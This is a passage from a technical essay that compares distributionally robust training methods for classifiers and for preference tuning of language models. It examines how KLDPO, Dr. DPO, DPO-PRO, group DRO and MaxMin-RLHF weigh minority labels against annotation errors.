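A developer who says only "we protect groups of 10% or more" could be using any of these. Under the first, a badly served 1% can never dominate training, while under the last two it can make up nearly the whole worst case. This is again the choice between failing many people moderately and failing a few severely, and a developer cannot settle it by asking which option is easiest to optimize. Duchi and Namkoong say the right choice of divergence and radius is an open question, and call the exact connection between group size and the set "challenging".

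### The worst-off group

Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as an application of John Rawls's theory of justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource to distribute. Rawls's difference principle favours arrangements that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He also argued that such arrangements are stable, because minorities have reason to accept them. In the paper, users who keep using the system play a role similar to that of citizens who consent.

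Rawls reached his principle by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this argument applies the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule for decisions under uncertainty. Concern for the worst off and caution under uncertainty therefore lead to the same objective, as they did with the Kolm-Pollak formula.

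The analogy has limits. Rawls's principles concern the basic structure of society, and *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) considers it an open question whether they can justify fairness measures for particular systems. "Worst off" also means something different in DRO. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) notes that applying the difference principle requires identifying the worst-off group and measuring its welfare. DRO identifies the worst off by their loss on one product, so a wealthy person with an unusual accent could count as worst off while a poor person whom the speech recognizer understands would not.

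*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) raises a different problem with methods that compare group averages, which is that they miss the worst-off individuals when those individuals belong to a group that does well on average. A chi-squared set does better here because it gives weight to high losses wherever they occur, but the people it protects may have nothing in common.

Hashimoto and colleagues take no position on whether Rawls was right. They list several standard criticisms, including the economist John Harsanyi's view that one should maximize total welfare while allowing for diminishing returns. Atkinson's formula with a moderate ε does roughly that. A developer who prefers Harsanyi's view to Rawls's principle has a reason to choose a smaller radius, even if she agrees with a Rawlsian about which groups exist.

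### High losses that no group shares

A set that contains every possible group above a certain size also contains every other collection of examples above that size, which could be transcription errors, jokes, or bad data that someone supplied deliberately. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss groups created by an adversary "can easily resemble a minority group". They also advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the minorities it finds may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

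Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a related weakness in classification. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, the worst case raises the weight of all mistakes equally. The worst-case loss then depends only on the overall error rate, so a model whose errors all fall on one minority scores the same as one that spreads the same number of errors evenly. The paper also shows that, with the smoother losses developers use in training, a sufficiently flexible model can again end up optimal for the original data.

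The problem also affects KL sets. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, calculate the radius needed to cover changes in the share of a known group. If the group makes up 20% of the training data and could make up anywhere from 10% to 90% of users, the radius has to be at least 1.15. A set that large also contains populations with corrupted labels and altered features, and these can determine the worst case. To avoid this, they let only the group's share vary, which requires knowing who belongs to it.

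Zhai and colleagues tested how much outliers matter. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, DRO was less accurate than average-loss training, both overall and for the worst-served demographic group. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, choosing those with the highest losses, and DRO became accurate and stable. This supports the outlier explanation, but high loss was the only evidence that the removed examples were outliers. Some may have been correct records of people whose outcomes the model predicted badly.

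Their own method, DORO, discards the highest-loss fraction ε of each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table gives accuracy for the worst-served group on COMPAS, CelebA (photographs of faces) and CivilComments (online comments, some toxic).

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
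| CivilComments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO has the highest accuracy in each row, although its lead over DRO on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Both robust methods lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95% to between 82% and 84%.

The hyperparameters cast more doubt on the idea that a radius represents a group's size. The smallest group in CelebA has about 0.8% of the data, yet DORO performed best on the worst-off group with the minimum group size set to 25%. The loose formula explains part of this gap, since a setting of 25% gives a radius of 9, which covers groups down to 10%, but that is still about twelve times the size of the smallest group. In several CelebA runs, Zhai and colleagues discarded 1% of each batch as outliers, so the method could in principle have removed the entire smallest group. They also used group labels to select the final models, and found selection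 without labels very hard.

Deciding which records count as outliers is also a judgment about people. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) gave less influence to census records that combined a large capital gain with a reported income of $50,000 or less. Some of these records could be errors, but others could belong to people who sold a house in a year when they earned little.

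Another reply is to protect only groups that can be identified from patterns in the data. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model to find regions where the first makes many errors. The second model has difficulty singling out scattered errors, so they get less weight. The team measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. On census income data, the worst-served group's score was 0.881, compared with 0.867 for ordinary training and 0.843 for DRO tuned as Hashimoto's team had proposed. On COMPAS, it was 0.658, slightly below ordinary training at 0.674 but well above DRO at 0.572. Race was much harder to infer from the COMPAS data, and the method has no guarantee for groups that can't be detected from the features or labels. Choosing the second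 model's complexity also implicitly decides which patterns count as groups. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) instead learns the groups first, then applies DRO to them.

Duchi and two of the original researchers, Hashimoto and Namkoong, offer a third reply in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020). In their method, the worst case varies only the distribution of inputs, while the distribution of labels for each input stays fixed. The developer still states a minimum group size, but a group now gains weight only if its expected loss is high, not merely because it has a run of unlucky labels. Unreliable labels therefore do much less damage.

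In preference training, where the label is a person's choice between two responses, fixing the distribution of labels would protect people who ask unusual questions but not people who disagree with the majority about the same two responses, because the method averages everyone's choices before it looks for the worst case. Duchi and colleagues recognize that labels for the same input may differ between groups and extend the method to allow a limited amount of such variation, but the developer has to decide how much.

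## A label that disagrees with the majority: three robust versions of DPO

When most annotators prefer response A and one marks response B, the odd label could come from someone whose view is rare in the data, or from someone who clicked the wrong button. Three robust versions of DPO treat such a label differently. KLDPO, Xu and colleagues' KL method, raises its weight, which makes sense if it comes from an under-represented user. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), lowers its weight, which makes sense if it is an error. DPO-PRO, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), gives every comparison the same weight but allows for more disagreement on each one than the labels show.

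### Two signs for one formula

KLDPO starts from the worst case over a KL set. Write pᵢ for the original weight of comparison i, qᵢ for its new weight and ℓᵢ for its loss. Xu and colleagues look for the weights that make the expected loss as high as the radius allows. They attach a multiplier τ to the limit on the divergence and a multiplier μ to the requirement that the weights sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

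ℓᵢ − τ [log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1] − μ = 0

Solving for qᵢ gives weights proportional to pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ). The algorithm computes the DPO loss on every comparison in a batch, sets these weights, and then updates the model to lower the weighted loss.

In practice the ambiguity set is built around each batch, not the whole dataset. In their larger experiments, Xu and colleagues spread batches of 128 comparisons over several processors. They gathered all 128 losses before computing weights, because weights based on a handful of examples were too noisy. A group that supplies 1% of the data is missing from about 28% of such batches, and no temperature can give the group any weight in those batches.

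Wu and colleagues begin with the log-likelihood h, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. Their inner problem is

max over Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[h]

Since a high h means a low loss, the solution is the population on which the model already does best. The same derivation as before gives weights proportional to pᵢ exp(−ℓᵢ/β′), where β′ is the temperature, and the training loss becomes

−β′ log E_P[exp(−ℓ/β′)] = min over Q of { E_Q[ℓ] + β′ KL(Q, P) }

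The corresponding expression for KLDPO has a maximum instead of a minimum and subtracts the divergence instead of adding it. Wu and colleagues' method matches the optimistic criterion in Rahimian and Mehrotra's survey, which takes the best population in the set, although they describe it as "optimizing against the worst-case pairwise scenarios". They partly concede this in an appendix, where they note that the quantity to maximize is "traditionally a loss, but varies in different applications".

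The reversed sign also affects the paper's main guarantee. Its Theorem 4.2 presents the Dr. DPO loss as an upper bound on the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution. The proof, however, bounds the log-likelihood from above, which bounds the loss from below. A lower bound on the loss cannot show that the model will do well on correctly labelled data.

Later papers have grouped the two methods together. Kim and colleagues describe Xu and colleagues' method as extending the Dr. DPO approach to other distances, although the two methods move weight in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues distinguish the aims, saying that Dr. DPO addresses corrupted data but not distribution shift.

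The 90/10 example shows how large the difference is. As before, 90% of the comparisons have a loss of 0.2 and the disagreeing 10% have a loss of 2.0. Both temperatures are 1.

| Method | Weight on the disagreeing tenth | Expected loss | Share of the pull on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 10% | 0.38 | 35% |
| KLDPO | 40% | 0.92 | 76% |
| Dr. DPO | 1.8% | 0.23 | 8% |

The last column reflects how strongly a comparison pulls on the model during training, which depends on the comparison's weight and the slope of its loss. For DPO, the slope is proportional to the probability that the model assigned to the response the person rejected. That probability is 18% for agreeing comparisons and 86% for disagreeing ones, so under ordinary DPO each disagreeing comparison pulls almost five times as hard as an agreeing one. KLDPO increases this difference, while Dr. DPO reverses it, so that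 agreeing comparisons pull harder.

In his leaky-bucket experiment, Okun asked how much waste people would accept in a transfer from rich to poor. Dr. DPO reverses the direction of the transfer. At a temperature of 1, it favours a small reduction in the loss on a well-served comparison even if the loss on a badly served one rises by up to six times as much.

### A fixed temperature and a moving radius

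KLDPO fixes the temperature, so the radius of its ambiguity set depends on the current losses. Under the paper's statistical guarantee, the fitted parameters approach the ideal robust ones at a rate of n^(−1/4) as the number of comparisons n grows. That guarantee is for a set with a fixed radius, so it applies to a slightly different problem from the one the algorithm solves.

The next table shows how the implied radius changes with the loss on the disagreeing 10% when both temperatures are 1 and the loss on the other 90% is 0.2.

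| Loss on the disagreeing tenth | KLDPO: weight | KLDPO: implied radius | Dr. DPO: weight | Dr. DPO: implied radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21% | 0.057 | 4.3% | 0.022 |
| 2.0 | 40% | 0.31 | 1.8% | 0.055 |
| 3.0 | 65% | 0.88 | 0.7% | 0.080 |

Under KLDPO, the disagreeing tenth strongly influences the model, so its loss will tend to fall and the implied radius will shrink. Under Dr. DPO, a tenth with little weight may be served worse as training continues, which lowers its weight further and moves the implied radius toward its ceiling of 0.105, where the tenth has no weight. This resembles the disparity amplification that Hashimoto's team described, but it can happen without users leaving the product.

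Fixing the radius, as Jin and colleagues do, would avoid this drift. For KLDPO, this would require a one-dimensional search over losses the algorithm has already computed. The developer would still have to judge how much weight dissent should have, but could state that judgment before training begins.

### The case for reducing the weight

Dr. DPO is better justified than its worst-case description suggests. At the default β′ = 1, its loss is −log E_P[exp(h)], where exp(h) is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Minimizing the loss therefore maximizes the average of this probability.

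Suppose that annotators mark the wrong response at random a fraction f of the time, and let a be the average probability that the model assigns to the correct response. Its average probability on the recorded labels is then

(1 − f) a + f (1 − a) = f + (1 − 2f) a

As long as f is below one half, the model that maximizes this average also maximizes a, so random errors do not change which model is best. Ordinary DPO lacks this property. If everyone prefers A but a tenth of the labels are wrong, it trains the model to assign a 90% probability to A.

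If we treat the probability of a person's choice as that person's income in Atkinson's measure, β′ = 1 corresponds to ε = 0. At this setting, Dr. DPO counts a percentage point of probability equally for everyone. Someone who thinks probabilities are what matter to people could regard Dr. DPO as neutral and ordinary DPO, where ε = 1, as favouring the badly served.

Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO on random errors by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10% to 40% of the training comparisons from HH, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues between people and automated assistants. They measured how often each model ranked held-out pairs in the order the labels gave. With 40% of the labels swapped, DPO scored 55.2% and Dr. DPO 58.8%. GPT-4 also compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and chose Dr. DPO's 61.7% of the time and DPO's 49.0%.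 Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.7% when no labels were swapped, so this second measure does not seem to track label quality closely.

Dr. DPO also ranked more pairs correctly with no swaps, by 66.2% to 63.6%. Wu and colleagues infer that the original dataset contains label noise. This is plausible, and they point out that an earlier method also did better on this dataset when set to assume that 10% of labels were flipped. But minority views among the labelers could produce the same improvement. The held-out labels come from the same dataset, so a method that follows the majority more closely could score better whether the labels that disagree with the majority are mistakes or sincere opinions.

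Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment on "ambiguous" data, in which they masked or replaced some of the words in the text. Dr. DPO was again more accurate, by 56.1% to 54.4% with 15% of the words masked. Changing the words this way makes the text harder to read, but it does not give anyone a different opinion about the answers.

### Varying only the label

Kim and colleagues criticize both methods because their worst cases can involve unusual prompts or responses as well as unusual preferences. They argue that developers control how prompts and responses enter the data, so uncertainty about them falls as the data grow, whereas uncertainty about what people prefer persists. DPO-PRO therefore holds the prompt and the two responses fixed and varies only the probability that people would prefer the first response.

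Let q be the estimated probability and p the alternative. DPO-PRO allows any p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ q (1 − q)

This is a chi-squared set for a single yes-or-no question. With q = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, p can be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.93. The worst case is the end of that range that agrees least with the model's current ranking. If the model ranks the first response higher, the method trains it as though only 67% of people agreed. Because the worst case has an explicit formula, finding it adds almost no computation to training.

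KLDPO has one allowance for the whole batch, so a few comparisons with very high losses can receive most of the weight. DPO-PRO gives each comparison its own ambiguity set, so no comparison can use another's allowance. A small group that dissents strongly on one topic therefore gets the same limited increase as a group of the same size would get on any other topic.

The method requires data on how people divided on each comparison, but many datasets record only a single label, which makes q either 0 or 1. The usual chi-squared formula would then divide by zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this by multiplying both sides of the inequality by the denominator, as above, which forces p to equal q. With q = 1, no dissent is possible at any radius, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. They say that binary labels are then treated as ground truth.

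As a remedy, they suggest replacing a label of 1 with 1 − ε for some small ε. If ε is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, the method allows for up to 11.9% dissent. But it allows the same amount on every comparison, whether the question is about euthanasia or spelling. This disagreement comes from the developer's choice of ε, not from anyone's answers.

Suppose many people label the same pair of responses, a share s of them prefer A, and the model can assign any probability to that choice. Ordinary DPO's loss is lowest when the model's probability equals s. For KLDPO, the best odds are [s/(1 − s)] raised to the power τ/(1 + τ), which is a square root when τ is 1. For DPO-PRO, the best probability is the allowed one closest to 50%.

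| Annotators who prefer A | Ordinary DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 100% | 96% |

In the first row, where four people in ten dissent, Dr. DPO at its default setting trains the model toward certainty that the majority is right. (A β′ of 2 would lower this to 69%.) DPO-PRO trains it toward a probability of 50%, or no preference, and at this radius it does so whenever between about 35% and 65% of people prefer A. In DPO, a target of 50% means that the model keeps the relative probabilities it started with, so on closely divided questions, whoever built the starting model determines which answer it favors.

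This property helps explain the results on UltraFeedback, a public set of 60,000 comparisons. Kim and colleagues used a separate reward model to define the true preferences, then mixed each preference probability with its opposite. At their highest noise level, 60%, even a unanimous preference for A becomes a 40% preference for A, so the training data favour the wrong response. Every mixed probability is between 40% and 60%, and at a radius of 0.1, learning any preference would not reduce DPO-PRO's loss. Its win rate, as judged by the reward model, was 24.1%, compared with 21.8% for DPO and 21.4% for Dr. DPO. DPO-PRO may have done better because it learned very little from the misleading labels.

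With no added noise, the same radius reduced the win rate from DPO's 29.8% to 27.2%. At 30% noise, Dr. DPO did best, with 29.1%, and the three versions of DPO-PRO scored between 27.0% and 27.8%. According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO led at every noise level on this measure, but the paper's table shows otherwise. Dr. DPO's lead at 30% noise is to be expected, because most labels are still right and the rest are random errors, which is the situation Dr. DPO is suited for.

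### A test with a maternal health programme

Kim and colleagues also applied the three methods to a task where the choice of method affects who receives help. The nonprofit ARMMAN sends preventive care messages to mothers by phone, but its health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week. In the experiment, a language model turns an instruction such as "Prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a scoring rule, and a simulation based on the programme's data shows who would be called under it.

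The researchers generated 20 candidate rules for each of 190 instructions and formed 50 pairs from each set. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the simulated outcomes of each pair ten times, and q was the share of those ten comparisons that favoured one rule. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each method, using a radius of 0.1 for DPO-PRO, and used GPT-4o-mini again to compare the resulting rules with those in the training data.

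| Noise added to the preferences | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO had the highest win rate with noisy preferences and the lowest without noise. Robustness does not explain why its win rate rose by almost 29 percentage points when the researchers added noise. With 30% noise and this radius, the method learns a preference only from pairs on which the judge gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, which may have acted as a useful filter. The table omits the model before preference training, so one cannot tell how much of the result came from staying close to that model.

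No mother or health worker took part in the comparisons. The disagreement that DPO-PRO allowed for was one language model's inconsistency over ten attempts. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about using such a judge in place of people. It compared the spread of models' answers with the spread of human labels on five datasets. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on checkable answers were markedly worse at matching the human spread when human disagreement was high, while step-by-step prompting helped models trained with RLHF.

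Two of the rules in the paper show what caution meant in practice. Given the instruction "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries", the DPO model gave extra points for age, little education and low income. The DPO-PRO model left out income but kept education. For an instruction to prioritize midday calls, the DPO model gave points to women who had registered through a nongovernmental organization and had a call slot of either 10:30 to 12:30 or 12:30 to 3:00. The DPO-PRO model gave these points only for the later slot. Kim and colleagues attribute the broader rules to spurious correlations in noisy data and consider the narrower ones safer. They may be right about income, since the instruction did not mention it. But 11:30 can reasonably count as midday, and women in the earlier slot lose their priority under the narrower rule. Someone who runs the programme could better judge which mistake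 is worse.

### Whether β already sets a radius

Wu and colleagues make a more general claim, that ordinary DPO is itself a robust method and its penalty strength β already implies a radius. They consider the problem of finding the language model π with the highest expected reward r, subject to KL(π, π₀) ≤ ρ, where π₀ is the starting model. The multiplier on this limit is β, and they give its best value as

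β = √( Var_π₀[r] / 2ρ )

Here Var_π₀[r] is the variance of the reward across the starting model's responses. A lower β therefore corresponds to a larger radius. In their experiments, the best β fell as they lowered the quality of the data used to build the starting model. This fits the idea that a worse starting point calls for searching further from it.

The formula is an approximation for small radii. Suppose a starting model gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and −1. At β = 5, the formula gives a radius of 0.02, which is almost exact. At β = 1, it gives 0.5, while the true divergence is 0.33. At β = 0.1, the value used in most of the paper's experiments, it gives 50, although the divergence in this example cannot exceed 0.69.

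A more basic limit is that the set contains language models near the starting model, not populations of users. The optimization selects the model with the highest reward, without accounting for the least favourable case. A developer who lowers β lets the model move further from the starting model, toward whatever the annotators rewarded, but this does not protect people who would have rewarded something else.

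Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, find a different ambiguity set in the same penalty. They show that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to preparing for the worst reward function in a certain set. In DPO's notation, the set for a single response includes every reduction Δ in the rewards that satisfies

E_π₀[ exp(Δ/β) ] ≤ 1

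(The paper writes the penalty strength as 1/β, so a larger β in the paper means a weaker penalty.) For any reward function in the set, the model's expected reward is at least the value of the penalized objective. The condition limits the reduction for any one response to β log(1/π₀), where π₀ is that response's starting probability. For a response that starts at 10%, the limit is 2.30 when β is 1 and 0.23 when β is 0.1.

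Lowering β makes the model less robust on Brekelmans's account but more robust on Wu's. These results are consistent because Wu's set contains models to search among, while Brekelmans's contains rewards to guard against. Brekelmans's set is closer to a concern about preference shift, since users who want something else would score the responses differently. But the starting model's probabilities determine the shape of that set. Responses to which the starting model gave low probability can lose more reward than likely ones, and there is no obvious reason why users should disagree more about the unlikely responses. A developer therefore could not cite β as evidence that she had prepared for a particular change in what people want.

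### Telling an error from a disagreement

The choice between KLDPO and Dr. DPO depends on whether the labels that disagree with the majority are mistakes or sincere dissent, and the losses alone don't show which. Wu and colleagues illustrate Dr. DPO with two comparisons, one with a flipped label. The flip is detected because the model gave the recorded choice a probability below one half, but a sincere minority opinion would look the same.

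Asking annotators the same question twice would help distinguish mistakes from minority views. If everyone holds the majority view but each answer has an independent 10% chance of being a slip, about 18% of people will change their answer and only 1% will choose the minority response both times. If 10% of people hold the minority view and nobody slips, no one will change their answer and 10% will choose the minority response both times. This test requires a dataset that records who gave each label. A developer could also use those records to check whether the same people dissent on related questions, which would suggest a shared outlook rather than scattered mistakes.

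Consistency does not prove a sincere preference, however. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes random disagreement, from causes such as fatigue or inattention, from systematic disagreement. An annotator who misread the instructions could give the same wrong answer every time. Ruling this out would require asking annotators for their reasons or including questions that test whether they understood the task. Where a prompt has a checkable answer, as in arithmetic, the developer can identify many errors directly instead of guessing from the loss.

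A third possibility is that the annotator had no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is true of many annotations, particularly on complex and value-laden questions, and that researchers have put more effort into modelling and aggregating labels than into checking what they measure. It recommends building checks into preference datasets so that developers can tell whether people hold different preferences or none. For example, developers could show people the same two responses in the opposite order and see whether they still choose the same one.

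DPO-PRO trains the model toward no preference on an even split, whether the split comes from people who do not care or from two groups who care a great deal. This seems right in the first case, but in the second it leaves the starting model's preference in place and satisfies at most one of the groups.

Definitions can also settle the issue before anyone looks at the evidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) separates annotation disagreements from annotation errors, which it describes as logical inconsistencies and filters out. In its example of a disagreement, two annotators both rate the first response as good, but one rates the second as normal and the other rates it as bad, so they still agree about which response is better. Someone who preferred the second response would fall outside this definition of disagreement, although KLDPO and Dr. DPO differ most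 in how they treat that person.

Within one dataset, slips may account for most of the odd labels on long technical answers, and sincere dissent for most of them on questions about religion or politics. Using a single temperature for all comparisons assumes that a high loss means the same thing on every topic. A developer with repeated labels could instead estimate the rate of slips separately for each kind of question, then correct for it before deciding how much extra weight to give the remaining dissent. DORO similarly discards the highest losses before reweighting the rest, but it uses only the losses to decide what to discard.

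## Groups listed in advance or found by clustering

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can find the worst case by varying the shares of whole groups of people instead of the weights of single comparisons. A careless click then gains weight only if its group does badly on average. In one 2024 method of this kind, the developer lists the groups, and in another, an algorithm infers them from people's choices. A 2026 method adds separate allowances for changes in what people ask and what they prefer. Each of these methods requires someone to decide what counts as a group, and people outside the resulting groups have no protection of their own.

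### The list as the ambiguity set

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-served group among those the developer has defined. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied it for classifying images and text. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied it to DPO. They call their method GRPO, an abbreviation that more often refers to an unrelated algorithm, group relative policy optimization. Write L_g for the average DPO loss on comparisons from group g. The objective is

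min over π of max over g of L_g(π) = min over π of max over w of Σ w_g L_g(π)

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because the highest weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Ramesh and colleagues note that the corresponding ambiguity set contains every mixture of the listed groups' data. There is no radius to choose, so the list of groups defines the whole set.

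A listed group with 1% of the data counts as much as one with 60%, so where the developer draws group boundaries can change whom training concentrates on. Suppose country A has an average loss of 1.1 and country B has an average loss of 1.0. Half of country B's data comes from cities, where the loss is 0.6, and half from villages, where it is 1.4. Training concentrates on country A if the list contains countries, but on country B's villagers if it separates cities from villages, even though nobody's answers have changed.

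Reweighting the listed groups does not help groups that cut across them. If women gave half the labels in every listed country, they make up half of every mixture, so the worst case cannot raise their weight however poorly the model performs for them. By contrast, the chi-squared set of Hashimoto's team covers women and villagers without anyone naming them, but only if they make up a large enough share of the data.

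The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the weight of the group it came from by exp(η ℓ N/N_g), where N is the size of the dataset, N_g is the size of the group and η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the model on that comparison, with the step multiplied by w_g N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for how rarely small groups come up. It also makes the weights change abruptly, because one comparison from a 1% group moves that group's weight as much as fifty comparisons with the same loss move the weight of a 50% group. A group's weight depends on all its losses since training began, so it falls only when other groups start doing worse. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the best worst-group loss at a rate of T^(−1/2) after T steps, under assumptions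 that hold when only the model's last layer is trained. The bound gets looser as the smallest group gets smaller.

They also add the group's name to every prompt. The model can then learn to answer different groups differently, so any trade-off between groups comes from its limited capacity rather than from having to give them all the same answer. This can help users only if the deployed model is told which group each user belongs to.

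### Five countries

In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared their robust method with ordinary DPO and with a simpler correction that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction did almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the correction had no effect, and the robust method achieved a lower worst-group loss. In some configurations, though, a version of the robust method that used a squared loss instead of the DPO loss picked worse responses than its non-robust counterpart.

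They then used this squared-loss version to train Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, which gives the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer to a survey question. For each question, the country's most common answer became the preferred response, and another answer picked at random became the rejected one. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than the non-robust one, and the five countries' losses were closer together.

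Groups 2 and 5 started worst. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, 712 of the 2,539 examples, so weighting by inverse size would have reduced its influence when it needed more. This is a good argument for letting losses determine the weights.

The experiment is weaker evidence about conflicts of values. Each prompt asked for the "Opinion of people in" a named country, so the model was learning to report what people in each country think, and it could satisfy all five groups at once. Taking the most common answer also removed disagreement within each country. If 40% of Egyptians chose one answer and 35% another, the second could enter the data only as a rejected response.

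Sagawa and Hashimoto found a more general limit. A large enough network can fit all its training examples, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. The choice of groups then makes no difference, yet the network may still do badly on new examples from some of them. Group DRO helped once they added strong regularization or stopped training early, raising worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. A developer who publishes only her list of groups therefore leaves out the regularization or early stopping that also protects them.

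### Groups inferred from choices

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) finds groups by clustering instead of listing them in advance. The method requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but not the person's country, age or any other information about them. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices taken together, then refits each reward model to the people assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data, here the group memberships, is missing.

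The second stage trains one language model for everybody:

max over π of { min over u of E_π[r_u] − β KL(π, π₀) }

Here r_u is the reward model for group u. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward.

With clustering, the number of groups determines which annotators count as a group, as the list did in GRPO. Suppose 60 annotators want one kind of answer, 30 want a second and 10 want a third. With two groups, the 10 will probably be placed in whichever larger group they resemble more, and that group's reward model will mostly reflect the larger group's preferences. With three groups, the 10 get their own reward model and count as much as the 60.

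Assignments can also go wrong when people label few comparisons. Suppose two groups have opposite tastes, and each person follows their group's taste 70% of the time. With five comparisons per person, the algorithm would put about 16% of people in the wrong group even if both reward models were perfect. With 25 comparisons per person, it would misplace fewer than 2%.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. If developers fit a single reward model to everyone, there is a minimum shortfall for a given group compared with a model trained for that group alone. This minimum grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls.

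Their first experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews. In the simulated population, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive reviews. These preferences are easy to reconcile, since a review can be both.

The larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, with instructions that gave each group a different preference. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every simulated user in the right group. The team also measured how accurately a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. When the groups were equal in size, it ranked 70.4% of the second group's pairs correctly. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

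GPT-4 then judged language models trained from Tulu2-7B, an open model, on 50 prompts. In one of the three datasets, the MaxMin model beat Tulu2-7B 60.0% of the time by the second group's standards. A model trained with a single reward beat it 45.1% of the time when the groups were split 10 to 1, and 52.0% when they were equal. The paper describes the users in its clustering experiment as evenly split, so 52.0% is the fairer comparison. In the other datasets, the MaxMin model's advantage over the single-reward model trained on equal groups was two to three points, which could easily be chance with so few prompts.

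*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served them worse as their share fell. MaxMin-RLHF's objective ignores group size, but each reward model is still trained on its own group's data, and giving a small group more weight does not make up for having less data about what its members want.

The starting model can also favour the majority, because it learned from examples in which the majority's behaviour was more common. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses clustering to create separate starting models for majority and minority users. The KL penalty then keeps each group's answers close to those of a starting model that resembles that group.

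### Separate radii for shares, prompts and labels

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three kinds of change in one ambiguity set. A population in the set is a mixture Σ w_g Q_g that satisfies three conditions:

- **Group shares.** The shares w lie within a total variation distance ρ_group of the shares in the training data.
- **Prompts.** The prompts in each group lie within a Wasserstein distance ρ_prompt of that group's training prompts.
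- **Labels.** On any comparison, the recorded preference is reversed with a probability of at most ρ_label.

This separation improves on a single radius for whole comparisons. A developer using KLDPO cannot specify how much of the allowance is for new questions and how much is for new opinions, while TPO lets her set the allowance for questions to zero and keep the one for opinions. The three allowances also add up, because the worst case can combine a larger share for the worst-served group with the most difficult prompts and reversed labels for that group.

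Jian and Yang write that the groups have "no natural geometry", so for the group shares they set the distance between every pair of groups to 1. The Wasserstein distance then reduces to total variation. At a radius of 0.2, a group with 3% of the data could reach 23%, regardless of which other groups shrink.

The label radius has the clearest meaning. Let M be the margin, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, so that σ(M) is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. If the label is reversed with probability e, the expected loss is

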